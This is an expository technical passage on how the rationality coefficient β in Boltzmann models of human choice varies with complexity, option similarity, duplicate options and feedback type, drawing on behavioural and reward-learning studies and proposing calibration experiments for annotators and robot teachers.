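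The lottery data also show that a real change in noise can make a correct reward function look wrong if engineers keep β constant. Enke and Shubatt fitted a model using only problems with a safe alternative and no losses. In this model, reward is the payout raised to a power α, so a value below 1 means aversion to risk. The fitted α was 0.77 when the lottery had a higher average payout than the safe alternative, but when it had a lower one, α was 1.04, which implies a slight taste for risk. Complexity had pulled choices towards 50% in both groups, and with β held constant, this appeared in the fit as two different attitudes to risk.

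### Mental load and patience

Mental load has an advantage over lottery complexity as a test because researchers can ask people the same questions with and without it. *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models* (Guo, Roelofs and Figner, 2025) cites experiments by Jiang and Dai and by Olschewski and colleagues on choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. In these experiments, load mainly made choices less consistent and had less effect on the discount rate, which measures impatience.

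In the standard model, a sum of money due in D days is worth

amount / (1 + kD),

where k is the discount rate, and β multiplies the difference between the values of the two options. Suppose a person normally has a k of 0.01 and a β of 1. Her chance of choosing the later payment changes in different ways if load makes her noisier or more impatient:

| | €25 in 14 days over €20 now | €21 in 14 days over €20 now |
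|---|---|---|
| No load | 87% | 17% |
| Load halves β | 72% | 31% |
| Load doubles k | 38% | 3% |

More noise moves choice rates towards 50% in both kinds of question, while more impatience makes the later payment less attractive in both. A study with both kinds can separate these effects, so the results on load support a change in noise over a change in what people want.

Occasional lapses could also explain a fall in β under load. Guo and colleagues simulated people's choices and replaced up to a quarter of them with outliers. Even a few outliers badly distorted the estimate of consistency, so they recommend fitting methods that give less weight to very surprising choices. If β falls under load when fitted by maximum likelihood but hardly changes with one of these methods, lapses are a more likely cause than a general rise in noise.

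### Larger payoffs in games

Multiplying every payoff by the same number greater than 1 increases the reward gap, so the Boltzmann model predicts more consistent choices with no change in β. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) tested this in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, using games where two players each choose between two moves. They used the logit version of quantal response equilibrium, in which both players follow the Boltzmann rule and each correctly expects how the other actually plays. The data gave little support to the model's predictions about payoff size.

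Suppose a player's better move is worth 1 more than the other and she picks it 73% of the time, which gives a fitted β of 1. If all payoffs quadruple and expectations don't change, she should pick it 98% of the time at the same β. If she still picks it 73% of the time, the fitted β falls to 0.25.

The failure is evidence against using one β for every player and every payoff size. McKelvey and colleagues got a significantly better fit by allowing players to differ, which suggests pooling unlike people was part of the problem. But noise may also have risen with the payoffs. Enke and Shubatt found more mistakes on lotteries with larger payouts, even though the bonus was fixed, perhaps because larger numbers are harder to combine. Players may also care less than four times as much about four times the money. Raising all the payoffs can't separate these explanations, since it changes both the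 money at stake and the numbers people process. Showing the same sums in cents instead of dollars would change only the numbers.

### The same people in three learning tasks

Eckstein and colleagues had 291 people aged 8 to 30 each complete three tasks in a single session. In the first, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was right 70% of the time. In the second, they looked for coins in two boxes, and the box with the coins switched without warning. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture, from feedback that was always right. They had to remember up to five pictures at once.

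The decision-noise parameter in the first two tasks is the inverse of β. It averaged 0.095 in the butterfly task and 0.33 in the box task, which correspond to β values of about 10.5 and 3. Noise varied more between tasks than between people doing the same task. The third task used a different noise parameter, so its average isn't comparable.

People's relative positions were more stable. People who were noisier in the butterfly task tended to be noisier in each of the others, but noise in the box task didn't predict noise in the picture task. To find out how much agreement their methods could detect, Eckstein and colleagues simulated people with the same parameters in every task and fitted them in the same way. The correlations between tasks for these simulated people served as a ceiling for the real ones. For decision noise, the real correlation reached the ceiling between the butterfly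 and picture tasks but was significantly below it for the other two pairs. Estimation error alone therefore doesn't explain the weak agreement in those pairs.

The results are strong evidence of drift but much weaker evidence about its cause. Someone who keeps checking the other box may be exploring sensibly, because the coins might have moved, but this looks like noise in a model that omits the value of checking. The rewards in these models are also estimates that depend on a learning rate, which sets how far each outcome changes the person's expectations. The average rate after a reward was 0.22 in the butterfly task and 0.77 in the box task. Guo and colleagues point out that the learning rate and β can partly compensate for each other. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that the same parameter captured different processes in different tasks, which favours structural misspecification. But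 the tasks all differed in feedback, memory demands and stability, so the design can't rule out a real change in noise or show which difference mattered.

### People who judge language-model outputs

Four studies from 2026 measure consistency among people judging language models, but none varies reward gap and evaluation difficulty independently. In the project behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people said which of two responses they preferred and by how much. Ten participants repeated some of the comparisons after three days. They favoured the same response in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

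One β can explain both figures if the gap is about twice as large for "much better" as for "slightly better", since the agreement rates imply log-odds of about 1.7 and 0.9 if nobody answered "about the same" on the repeat. Difficulty that comes from a smaller gap would be harmless, but people may also have said "slightly" because a pair was hard to evaluate, and the study has no separate measure of that. The sample is also so small that, even if all the answers were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

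In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated each pair of responses for similarity in form and similarity in meaning. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.61 for form and 0.33 for meaning. Yet individual annotators gave stable ratings when they saw a pair again after a delay, with the responses in reverse order. If that stability holds for meaning as well as form, the annotators probably disagreed about what counts as similar meaning, and a model with one shared reward would wrongly treat that disagreement as noise. The difference between form and meaning may be smaller than these scores suggest, because two annotators' ratings were within one point of each other 84% of the time for form and 82% for meaning, and this kind of agreement score can be low just because most ratings fall in a narrow range.

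Disagreement between people is a poor measure of difficulty. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items, and the paper treats disagreement as a valid measure of an item's difficulty. Anyone who sorted the items this way and then fitted β would find less consistency on the "difficult" items because those items were selected for disagreement. A small reward gap, a long text or a real difference in taste would each put an item in that group.

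Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that much of what RLHF treats as noisy preference comes from annotators who have no opinion but answer anyway, or who respond to wording or to the order of the options. In two data sets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency was systematically biased in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

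The bias points to structural misspecification, but the shift in the averages is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who clicks at random on a 100-point scale averages about 50, so removing random clickers would also move the average for any prompt that other annotators rate near 0 or 100. Prompts that consistent annotators rate near 50 would make a better test, because random clicking couldn't explain a clear lean to one side among the inconsistent annotators on those prompts.

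## Shifts with the similarity of the options

Similar options can change the fitted β in two ways. When a question has three or more options and some are near-copies, the Boltzmann model counts each copy separately, while the person choosing may treat the copies as one option. When there are only two options, people find them easier to compare if they share most of their features, so similar pairs tend to give a higher β. Merging the copies can fix the first problem but not the second.

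### Counting copies as separate options

The standard illustration is a commuter who likes driving and taking the red bus equally, and does each half the time. The bus company adds a blue bus on the same route at the same times, and she doesn't care about colour. The Boltzmann model now gives each of the three equally good options a third of her trips, so predicted driving falls from 50% to 33%. She would presumably still drive half the time and split her other trips between the buses, since the blue bus gives her no reason to drive less. This is the red-bus/blue-bus problem, and it arises because Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus the same when the blue bus is added.

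To see what copies do to β, suppose the annotator picks the best of several summaries. One is better than the rest by a gap of Δ, and the others are k rewordings of a single worse summary. She treats the rewordings as one option, so her log-odds of picking the better summary are βΔ. If the engineers fit a coefficient b and count every rewording, their model gives log-odds of bΔ − ln k, because k options now compete with the better one. Setting the two equal gives

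b = β + ln k / Δ.

If the k rewordings are copies of the better summary instead, b = β − ln k / Δ. With a gap of 1, a true β of 1 and three copies, the engineers would fit b = 2.10 in the first case and b = −0.10 in the second.

The annotator picks a good summary 73% of the time in both cases. When three of the four options are bad, random picking would succeed 25% of the time, so she looks much better than chance. When three of the four are good, random picking would succeed 75% of the time, so she appears to be slightly worse than chance.

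The size of the error depends on the gap:

| Reward gap Δ | No copies | Three copies of the worse summary | Three copies of the better summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.20 | −1.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.73 |

At any single gap, the wrong coefficient reproduces her choices exactly, including the even split among the copies. Across several gaps, the log-odds implied by the engineers' model still rise with slope β, but the line misses the origin by ln k. A change in noise would alter the slope, but the line would still pass through the origin.

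### An experiment with extra paths

This problem arises easily with robot paths, since almost every path has neighbours that differ from it by a few centimetres. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) tested whether people count such neighbours separately. The study recruited 80 people online and excluded 3 who failed an attention check. Participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. In the control trial, two equally short paths passed the obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, and a longer path through the obstacle served as the attention check. Other participants saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, equal to the original right-hand path in length and number of turns.

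In the control trial, 47.5% chose the left path. Based on that figure, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% would choose it once there were three paths on the right, while a model that counts those three as one predicted 47.5% again. The actual share was 41%. A chi-square test rejected the Boltzmann prediction (6.27 on 1 degree of freedom, p < 0.05) but not the second model's prediction (0.72, p = 0.4).

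The evidence is weaker than these tests suggest, because they treat the 47.5% as exact. Based on the reported sample sizes, 19 of 40 people went left in that group, compared with 15 of 37 in the other. With sampling error in both groups included, the result is about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction (p ≈ 0.08). About 96 people per group would have given an 80% chance of detecting a departure of this size. The best estimate is that participants treated the three right-hand paths as about 1.3 options, but the data are compatible with anything from one to three.

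If the 41% is close to the truth, adjusting β can't fix the Boltzmann model. When all four paths are equally good, the model gives each of them 25% at every value of β. Even if the model includes the control group's slight preference for the right, β would have to become negative and about seven times as large in magnitude to predict 41%, which would mean that people strongly avoid the side they like better.

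### Weighting options by similarity

The model that Bobu and colleagues propose, called LESS, divides each option's Boltzmann weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is. In the notation used so far,

P(c) is proportional to exp(β · r(c)) / Σ s(c, c′).

Here s is the similarity between two options. Ignoring a constant that cancels, s is 1 when their features are identical and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The sum runs over all options, including c itself. An option unlike any other has a sum of 1 and keeps its full weight. Three exact copies each have a sum of 3, so each gets a third of the usual weight and together they count as one option.

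Partial similarity gives predictions between these two extremes. Suppose the rewards are equal and each pair of right-hand paths has a similarity of 0.5. Each path's sum is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so each weighs 1/2 and the three together weigh 1.5, compared with 1 for the left path. The model therefore predicts that 40% of people go left. The prediction can range from 25% to 50% depending on the similarity function, so the observed 41% isn't evidence for this particular formula over other ways of grouping options.

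The similarity function has a bandwidth, which sets how quickly s falls with distance. Bobu and colleagues choose it by finding the value that best describes how the options are spread out, without using anyone's choices. (As printed, their rule counts each path as its own neighbour, which would push the bandwidth to zero and turn LESS back into the Boltzmann model. A working version has to leave that term out.)

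They also simulated demonstrations from both models under eight rewards, with 1,200 sets per model. Fitting gave the true reward more probability when it used the model that had generated the demonstrations. Someone who uses LESS on people who really do count every copy will therefore infer the reward less accurately.

The simulations also show that the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration in a dense region, where many similar paths surround the demonstrated one, because it must account for many good alternatives, and too much from one in a sparse region. This is the ln k effect again, since the surrounding paths act like copies of the better option and lower the fitted β, while many similar bad paths elsewhere raise it. With demonstrations, the number of copies also depends on the option set that the modeller assumes.

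In a test with a real robot arm, 12 people each demonstrated how to carry a coffee mug. Bobu and colleagues analysed every demonstration with ten random samples of possible paths. For the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model when the samples had 10, 30 or 100 paths, but not 300 or 1,000. When they analysed all 12 demonstrations together, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so these results measure consistency, not accuracy.

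### Why similar pairs are easier to compare

Similarity can distort β even when there are only two options, where copies can't. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells an old example in which a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle, but still can't decide between it and the pony.

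Suppose the plain bicycle and the pony are equally good, and the bell adds 0.1 to the reward. If the child picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 95% of the time, the fitted β is the log-odds of 2.94 divided by 0.1, or about 29. The reward difference between the bicycle with the bell and the pony is also 0.1, but if the child picks the bicycle only 52.5% of the time, the fitted β is about 1. A Boltzmann model that used the β of 29 for both comparisons would predict 95% in both.

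Experiments show the same pattern. In 1969, Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. The difference in area was the same in the two comparisons that matter here, but the rectangles had similar shapes in only one. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon also describe a later study by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, who found two lotteries that each of 21 students liked about equally. They then paired each lottery with a third, which was obviously better or worse than one of the two and harder to compare with the other. Since the students liked the original two about equally, the gap to the third should be about the same in both comparisons.

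| Task | Better option chosen, similar pair | Better option chosen, dissimilar pair | β in the similar pair, relative to the dissimilar pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 85% | 67% | 2.4 times |
| Lotteries, third one better | 95% | 78% | 2.3 times |
| Lotteries, third one worse | 96% | 67% | 4.5 times |

The last column follows from the log-odds. The rectangles are the cleanest case because area is a known reward that doesn't depend on the participants' tastes.

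One explanation is that errors about shared features cancel. If two summaries have nine sentences in common, misjudging one of those sentences changes the annotator's opinion of both by the same amount. Natenzon (2019), in *Random Choice and Learning*, builds this idea into a model called the Bayesian probit, in which a person gets a noisy impression of every option and combines it with prior expectations. For pairs, Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, gives the probability of choosing the better option as

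Φ( √(p/2) · Δ / √(1 − σ) ),

where p is the precision of the impressions and σ is the correlation between their errors. Raising σ from 0 to 0.95 has the same effect as making the gap 4.5 times as large. Engineers who leave σ out would attribute this to β.

He and Natenzon study a family of such models, in which the probability depends on the reward gap divided by a distance d between the options. If the rest of the formula is the same as in the Boltzmann model, the log-odds are βΔ/d and the fitted coefficient is β/d. They prove that this family can describe a set of pairwise choices if and only if the choices meet one condition. For example, if a person picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the condition only requires that they pick A over C more than 60% of the time. In the Boltzmann model, that figure must be about 86%, because the log-odds of picking A over C must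 equal the sum of the other two log-odds.

The nested logit model, which economists often use for the bus problem, belongs to this family and connects the two effects of similarity. It sorts options into groups and gives each group a number λ between 0 and 1. A group of k equally good options counts as k^λ options, so copies count fully when λ is 1 and hardly at all when λ is near 0. He and Natenzon show that λ is also the distance between two options in the same group. In the path experiment, counting three paths as 1.3 options implies a λ of about 0.26. The nested logit model would then predict that people choosing between two of the right-hand paths have a β almost four times as high as people choosing between left and right, a comparison Bobu and colleagues didn't run.

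### When one option is better on every feature

The distance between options can shrink along with the gap, as it does with the two bicycles. An option that is slightly worse in one respect and equal in all others is easy to reject, because it has no advantage to weigh against the flaw. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, define the distance as the sum of the absolute differences in reward across features. In their model, the ease of a comparison depends on the reward gap divided by this distance. The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good on every feature, however small the gap, and it falls as the advantages and disadvantages grow.

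They tested this with 662 choices between phone plans that had two to four kinds of fee. Participants had to find the cheaper plan for a customer whose data usage they were told, so the gap between each pair of plans was known in dollars. People who saw the same pair twice changed their answer about 5% of the time when one plan was better in nearly every respect, and more than four times as often at the lowest ratios. A line fitted to the average error rates fell from 32% at a ratio of 0 to 6% at a ratio of 1. With the ratio held fixed, the size of the dollar gap had almost no effect on errors, which is hard to reconcile with any constant β.

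If annotators comparing summaries made errors at these rates, the engineers would fit very different coefficients:

| Lead in accuracy | Deficit in readability | Reward gap | Ratio | Errors | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 6% | 27.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6% | 2.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6% | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 19% | 1.45 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 27% | 1.00 |

In the top three rows, which have no trade-off, the error rate stays at 6%, so β falls in inverse proportion to the gap. An annotator who answers at random some of the time produces a similar fall at large gaps, so engineers who compare only pairs without trade-offs could mistake one cause for the other. Across the three rows with a gap of 1, only the trade-off changes, and β falls by almost two thirds.

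Some of these errors are probably not noise. If nobody did worse than chance on any pair, people would change their answers at least as often as they made errors. Someone who errs with probability e changes her answer with probability 2e(1 − e), which is at least e when e is at most one half. But at a ratio of 0.1, Shubatt and Yang's fitted lines give an error rate of about 29% and an inconsistency rate of about 24%. So some participants must have been wrong more often than right on some pairs, perhaps because they ignored one of the fees. Remembering an earlier answer could also have made them look more consistent. To the extent that people follow a shortcut, a lower β on pairs with trade-offs reflects structural misspecification as well as noise.

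Shubatt and Yang found similar patterns in choices between lotteries and between payments at different dates, where they had to estimate the rewards. Their lottery measure is closely related to Enke and Shubatt's excess dissimilarity, but it divides the gap by the distance instead of subtracting one from the other.

Engineers who want to correct β for similarity have to choose a distance measure, and the choice matters most when one option is better on every feature. Suppose one summary leads its alternative by 4 on a single feature, and another leads by 2 and 3 on two features but trails by 1 on a third, so both lead by 4 overall. Straight-line distance is 4 for the first comparison and 3.7 for the second, which would make the second easier despite its trade-off. Adding up the absolute differences gives 4 and 6, which correctly makes the second harder. In the phone-plan data, Shubatt and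 Yang found that other distance measures fitted about as well overall, but those measures predicted that some comparisons with a trade-off would be easier than comparisons without one, which the data strongly contradicted.

Natenzon's Bayesian probit has a different limitation. Most people would never choose $0 over a sure $5 or an 80% chance of $10, yet many would hesitate between the $5 and the gamble. Shubatt and Yang point out that the model can't produce this pattern, because a person who knows exactly how much better each option is than $0 also knows which of the two is better. Their own model avoids this problem by assuming that people learn which option is better but not by how much.

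### Varying similarity and copies separately

To test the effect of similarity, the engineers should keep the reward gap fixed and vary how much the summaries have in common. This is fairly easy with the earlier calibration reward, which adds a point for each correct statement and subtracts one for each invented statement. Adding one correct statement to a summary gives a pair with a gap of 1 and no trade-off. Adding three correct statements and two invented ones also gives a gap of 1, but the annotator has to weigh the correct statements against the invented ones. A third pair can use unrelated summaries that share no text and whose scores differ by 1. Neutral sentences can keep all the summaries about the same length, so that reading effort doesn't vary.

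About 85 pairs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Tversky and Russo found. The engineers should repeat the comparison at gaps of 2 and 4. If shared text halves the annotator's noise, her β will be twice as high on similar pairs as on dissimilar ones at every gap, and fitting a separate β to each kind will be enough. If she instead errs on 6% of pairs without a trade-off, whatever the gap, her β on those pairs will be 2.75 at a gap of 1, 1.38 at 2 and 0.69 at 4, and the engineers will need a different choice rule.

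To test for the effect of copies, the engineers should keep the rewards fixed and change only the number of rewordings. They could show a better and a worse summary with a gap of 1, then add two rewordings of the worse one, and in other questions two rewordings of the better one. What matters is how often the annotator picks any version of the better summary:

| Versions shown | She groups the copies | She counts each copy |
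|---|---|---|
| One better, one worse | 73% | 73% |
| One better, three worse | 73% | 48% |
| Three better, one worse | 73% | 89% |

If she treats the copies as a single option, about 66 questions with one version of each summary and 66 with three versions of the worse one would give an 80% chance of rejecting the Boltzmann model. Hausman and McFadden's option-removal test can detect the same failure in data that already contain copies. If merging the copies into one option makes the coefficients agree again, the engineers can keep the reward function and correct the option set.

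The rewordings have to be equally good, because a slightly worse copy can instead draw choices towards the original. Natenzon discusses an experiment by Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan in which female túngara frogs chose between recorded male calls. With only calls A and B, 37% chose A and 63% chose B. When the researchers added call C, which was worse than both but more like A, the share choosing A rose to 55%. In Natenzon's account, C is easy to compare with A, and the frogs treat A being clearly better than C as evidence that A is good. In the Boltzmann model, adding an option can only reduce the shares of the others, so A's share cannot rise at any value of β.

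## Shifts between types of feedback

When a person gives demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, engineers can fit a separate β to each type of feedback. The coefficients may differ because her choices are noisier in some types than in others. They may also differ because β multiplies a different quantity in each formula, or because the engineers are wrong about which options she was choosing from in one of the types.

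Suppose a teacher trains a robot to cross a floor of coloured tiles, using a calibration reward that gives each colour a known number of points per step. She can give feedback by steering the robot, comparing two recorded paths, or stopping the robot.

### What β multiplies in each formula

Ghosal and colleagues model the probability that a person chooses path A over path B with the usual P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is A's total reward minus B's.

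For a demonstration, they calculate a probability for each step and multiply these together. The probability of taking action a in situation s is

P(a) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over every action a′ available there. Q is the action's long-run value, meaning the points from the next tile plus those expected afterwards. For a stop after t steps, the options are all the possible stopping times:

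P(t) = exp(β · r(first t steps)) / Σ exp(β · r(first k steps)).

The same β can imply very different behavior in the first two formulas. Suppose that at each of 25 steps the teacher chooses between two tiles, one worth a point more than the other, and her choice doesn't affect which tiles she can reach later. With a β of 1, she picks the better tile 73% of the time, so her demonstration loses 6.7 points on average and has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being perfect. But if she compares a perfect path with one that is 6.7 points worse, the same β means she picks the perfect path 99.9% of the time. Poor demonstrations combined with near-perfect comparisons are therefore not, on their own, evidence of drift.

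The demonstration formula also depends on what the engineers expect the teacher to do after each action. Jeon and colleagues mention a version in which Q assumes perfect choices from then on. Ghosal and colleagues use a "soft" value, which assumes that she goes on making noisy choices and adds a bonus for having many actions open to her. Suppose a left turn leads to one exit worth 2 points, and a right turn leads to ten exits worth 1 point each. A teacher who judges each turn by its best exit, with a β of 1, turns left 73% of the time. The first version gives a fitted β of 1. The soft version gives 3.3, because the ten exits add ln 10 to the log-odds of turning right, just as ten copies would. (This assumes that the bonus is divided by β, which is the standard form. As printed, the formula omits the division and would give −0.77.)

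The β fitted to stops depends on what is assumed to happen after the stop. Ghosal and colleagues end the episode, while Jeon and colleagues have the robot stand still for the remaining time, collecting the points of its current tile at each step. Suppose the robot is on a tile worth −1 with ten steps left, and its planned path would lose 5 more points. Stopping it is 5 points better than letting it finish under the first assumption and 5 points worse under the second. If these are the teacher's only two options and the teacher stops the robot 90% of the time, the fitted β is 0.44 under the first assumption and −0.44 under the second.

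### Regret as a common scale

To make the coefficients comparable, the engineers can score every type by regret, which is the expected reward lost compared with perfect choices. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed this for comparisons of short path segments. If chance plays no part, a segment's regret is

regret = V(start) − (reward along the segment + V(end)),

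where V is the most reward the robot can still collect from a given position. The regret of a single action is V(s) − Q(s, a), with Q calculated for perfect choices afterwards. Since V(s) is the same for every action in that situation, it cancels out of the demonstration formula. The first version of that formula is therefore already a Boltzmann model of regret, and if the engineers score comparisons by regret too, β multiplies points lost in both.

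Regret and total reward can disagree about unfinished paths. In one example from Knox and colleagues, a robot loses a point for each step until it reaches its goal. One two-step segment heads towards the goal and the other away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the total-reward formula predicts that the teacher is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the value of β. But *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that the second segment has a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. If the teacher prefers the first segment 90% of the time, the regret formula gives a β of 0.55, but no β makes the total-reward formula fit her choices.

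Knox and colleagues had online workers compare segments of a delivery game, where reaching the destination earned 50 points and running into a sheep lost 50. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than total reward did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) lists a third candidate, the change in expected return, which also fitted human comparisons better than total reward did. These results support regret as a model of how people compare segments, but they don't show that people have the same β per point of regret when they give demonstrations.

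In some tasks, the choice between regret and total reward makes little difference. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, calculated a measure like regret for simulated walking robots. It was close to the total reward with the sign reversed, because the robot could usually expect about as much future reward at the end of a segment as at the start. The two measures also agree if both paths being compared start in the same place and run to the end of the task, provided nothing in the task is random.

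A more direct check is to ask the same question as a demonstration and as a comparison. The engineers can record which way the teacher turns at a junction, then later show her the full routes in both directions and ask which is better. Some comparisons have no equivalent demonstration. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* points out that a demonstration provides information only about paths with the same starting point, whereas a comparison can pair any two paths. A test for drift between the two types should therefore compare only paths that start in the same place.

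### Options the person never considered

For a demonstration, the engineers have to guess which routes the teacher considered. Suppose she thinks of five, one of them best and the other four each a point worse. With a β of 1, she takes the best route about 40% of the time. If the engineers assume that she chose among 100 routes, with the other 99 all a point worse than the best, the extra routes raise the fitted coefficient b just as copies of a worse summary did. With 99 inferior routes in the model instead of the 4 she considered,

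b = β + ln(99/4) = β + 3.21.

The direction of the error depends on whether the routes she overlooked were worse or better than her best one:

| Routes the engineers assume | Fitted β |
|---|---|
| The five she considered | 1.00 |
| Those five and 95 more, each a point worse than the best | 4.21 |
| Those five and one more, a point better than the best | −0.18 |

In the second row, the engineers credit her with rejecting 95 routes she never considered. In the third, they blame her for missing a good route she didn't know about, and one such route is enough to make her look worse than someone choosing at random.

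The coefficient of 4.21 correctly predicts how often she demonstrates the best route, but engineers who used it to interpret her comparisons would trust them far too much. For two paths that differ by a point, it predicts that she picks the better one 98.5% of the time, but she does so only 73% of the time.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied the same error with β fixed and the reward unknown. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because she notices only the flashy packet. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper packet will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

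In one simulation, a person always gave the best demonstration in her own option set, while the robot assumed a different set. When the robot's set contained all of her options plus some inferior ones, the robot was less certain about the reward than it should have been, but the effect on its later performance was negligible. When each set contained options missing from the other and the best option was only in the robot's set, the robot lost an average of 2.06 points compared with one that knew the right set. A few large losses account for most of that average, since the median loss was 0 and the largest was 24.7.

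The disasters can happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set, because the robot then learns the opposite of what she wants. If the engineers knew the reward and fitted β instead, the same choices would push β towards negative infinity. Both cases use the same demonstrations and assumed options, and the error ends up in whichever part of the model is fitted, the reward or β.

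Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards large option sets, because this makes the worst case less likely. That may be good advice for learning a reward with a fixed β, but large option sets make a fitted β harder to interpret, since extra inferior options inflate it. To check for this, the engineers could mark five routes on the floor and ask the teacher to demonstrate one of them. If β falls from about 4 to about 1, the assumed options were probably the problem. The marked routes should be no harder to steer along than the others.

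### A study with two types from the same people

Ghosal and colleagues collected demonstrations and comparisons from seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions, making 50 answers per person. They worked in the coloured grid from the paper's simulations, with a bonus of 250 points for reaching the goal within 25 steps.

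The researchers made the demonstrations difficult on purpose. Participants steered with the arrow keys while the program ran at six steps a second, and if they pressed nothing, the marker kept sliding in its last direction. For the comparisons, they had unlimited time and could see both paths and the number of steps each took on every colour, and their choices were close to optimal.

The researchers tested whether fitting β was useful by fitting it on four of the reward functions and using it to learn the fifth. They repeated this for each reward function, for a total of 35 trials. The fitted β led to better results than a β of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02), but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34). The improvement was clearest when the program could choose which type of feedback to use (p = 0.0001). Each person contributed five trials, so these p-values are probably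 too small if the tests treated all 35 as independent.

The study supports fitting β separately for each type but is weak evidence that β differs between types. The paper reports p-values but no fitted coefficients, so it doesn't show how far apart they were, or even that they differed significantly. The lack of improvement for comparisons doesn't show that β was near 1, since underestimating a reliable person does little harm. Some comparisons may also have been too easy to reveal β. If one path reached the goal and the other didn't, the gap would have been around 250 points, and a person with any β above about 0.02 would choose correctly more than 99% of the time.

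Even with the coefficients, the design could not separate the type of feedback from its difficulty. Suppose hurrying halves a person's β, or suppose giving a demonstration halves it even without time pressure:

| | Hurried demonstration | Unhurried demonstration | Hurried comparison | Unhurried comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurrying halves β | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Demonstrating halves β | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

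The study included only the first and last columns, which are the same in both rows. Participants also gave all their demonstrations before any of their comparisons, so practice or tiredness could have contributed. This limits the study's use for measuring drift, but it was designed to test the benefit of fitting β.

A follow-up could include all four conditions and vary their order between people, and it should keep the instructions constant. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same people gave demonstrations without guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after being told which features it needed to learn about. If guidance changes which routes people consider, β could shift between these conditions even though the type of feedback is the same.

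### Errors that affect only one type

A difference in the fitted coefficient between two types of feedback can help locate an error in the human model if the error should affect only one of them. Ghosal and colleagues give the example of a false belief about how actions work. Someone giving a demonstration has to predict what each action will do, so a false belief will distort her choices, but someone comparing two finished paths doesn't need to predict anything because she can see what happened.

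Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points if it works and loses 10 if the robot slips, while a safe route earns 7. The robot slips 20% of the time, so the shortcut is worth 6 on average. The teacher thinks it slips only 5% of the time, so she values the shortcut at 9. With a β of 1, she takes it 88% of the time. The engineers know the true slip rate and see that she usually chooses the option worth 1 point less, so they fit a β of −2. But if they show her a successful shortcut and a finished safe route, she picks the shortcut 95% of the time, which gives a β of 1.

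Clumsy steering could also lower β for demonstrations alone. The engineers can distinguish it from the false belief by fitting β separately to junctions with and without a risk of slipping. The false belief affects only the risky junctions, whereas clumsy steering should lower β at both kinds. If she has overlooked some routes, β should change when the engineers tell her about them.

Ghosal and colleagues argue for this difference between types of feedback but don't test it. They simulated short-sightedness in comparisons and stops, a bias that affects how people value a finished path as well as how they plan one. Fitting β improved reward learning substantially for short-sighted comparisons but only slightly for stops.

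The argument also assumes that people judge finished paths by their outcomes. Under the full regret model, which allows for chance, they judge the decisions instead. A teacher who believes the shortcut is the best choice might then prefer it even after seeing the robot slip, and her false belief would distort both types of feedback. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the interface can influence which they do. The engineers should therefore tell her to compare the points each path earned.

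### Ratings, corrections and other types

Metz and colleagues compared six types of computer-generated feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between such groups. They trained reward functions on each type, then added errors. In two walking tasks, the errors harmed learning from ratings and comparisons more than learning from scores for groups.

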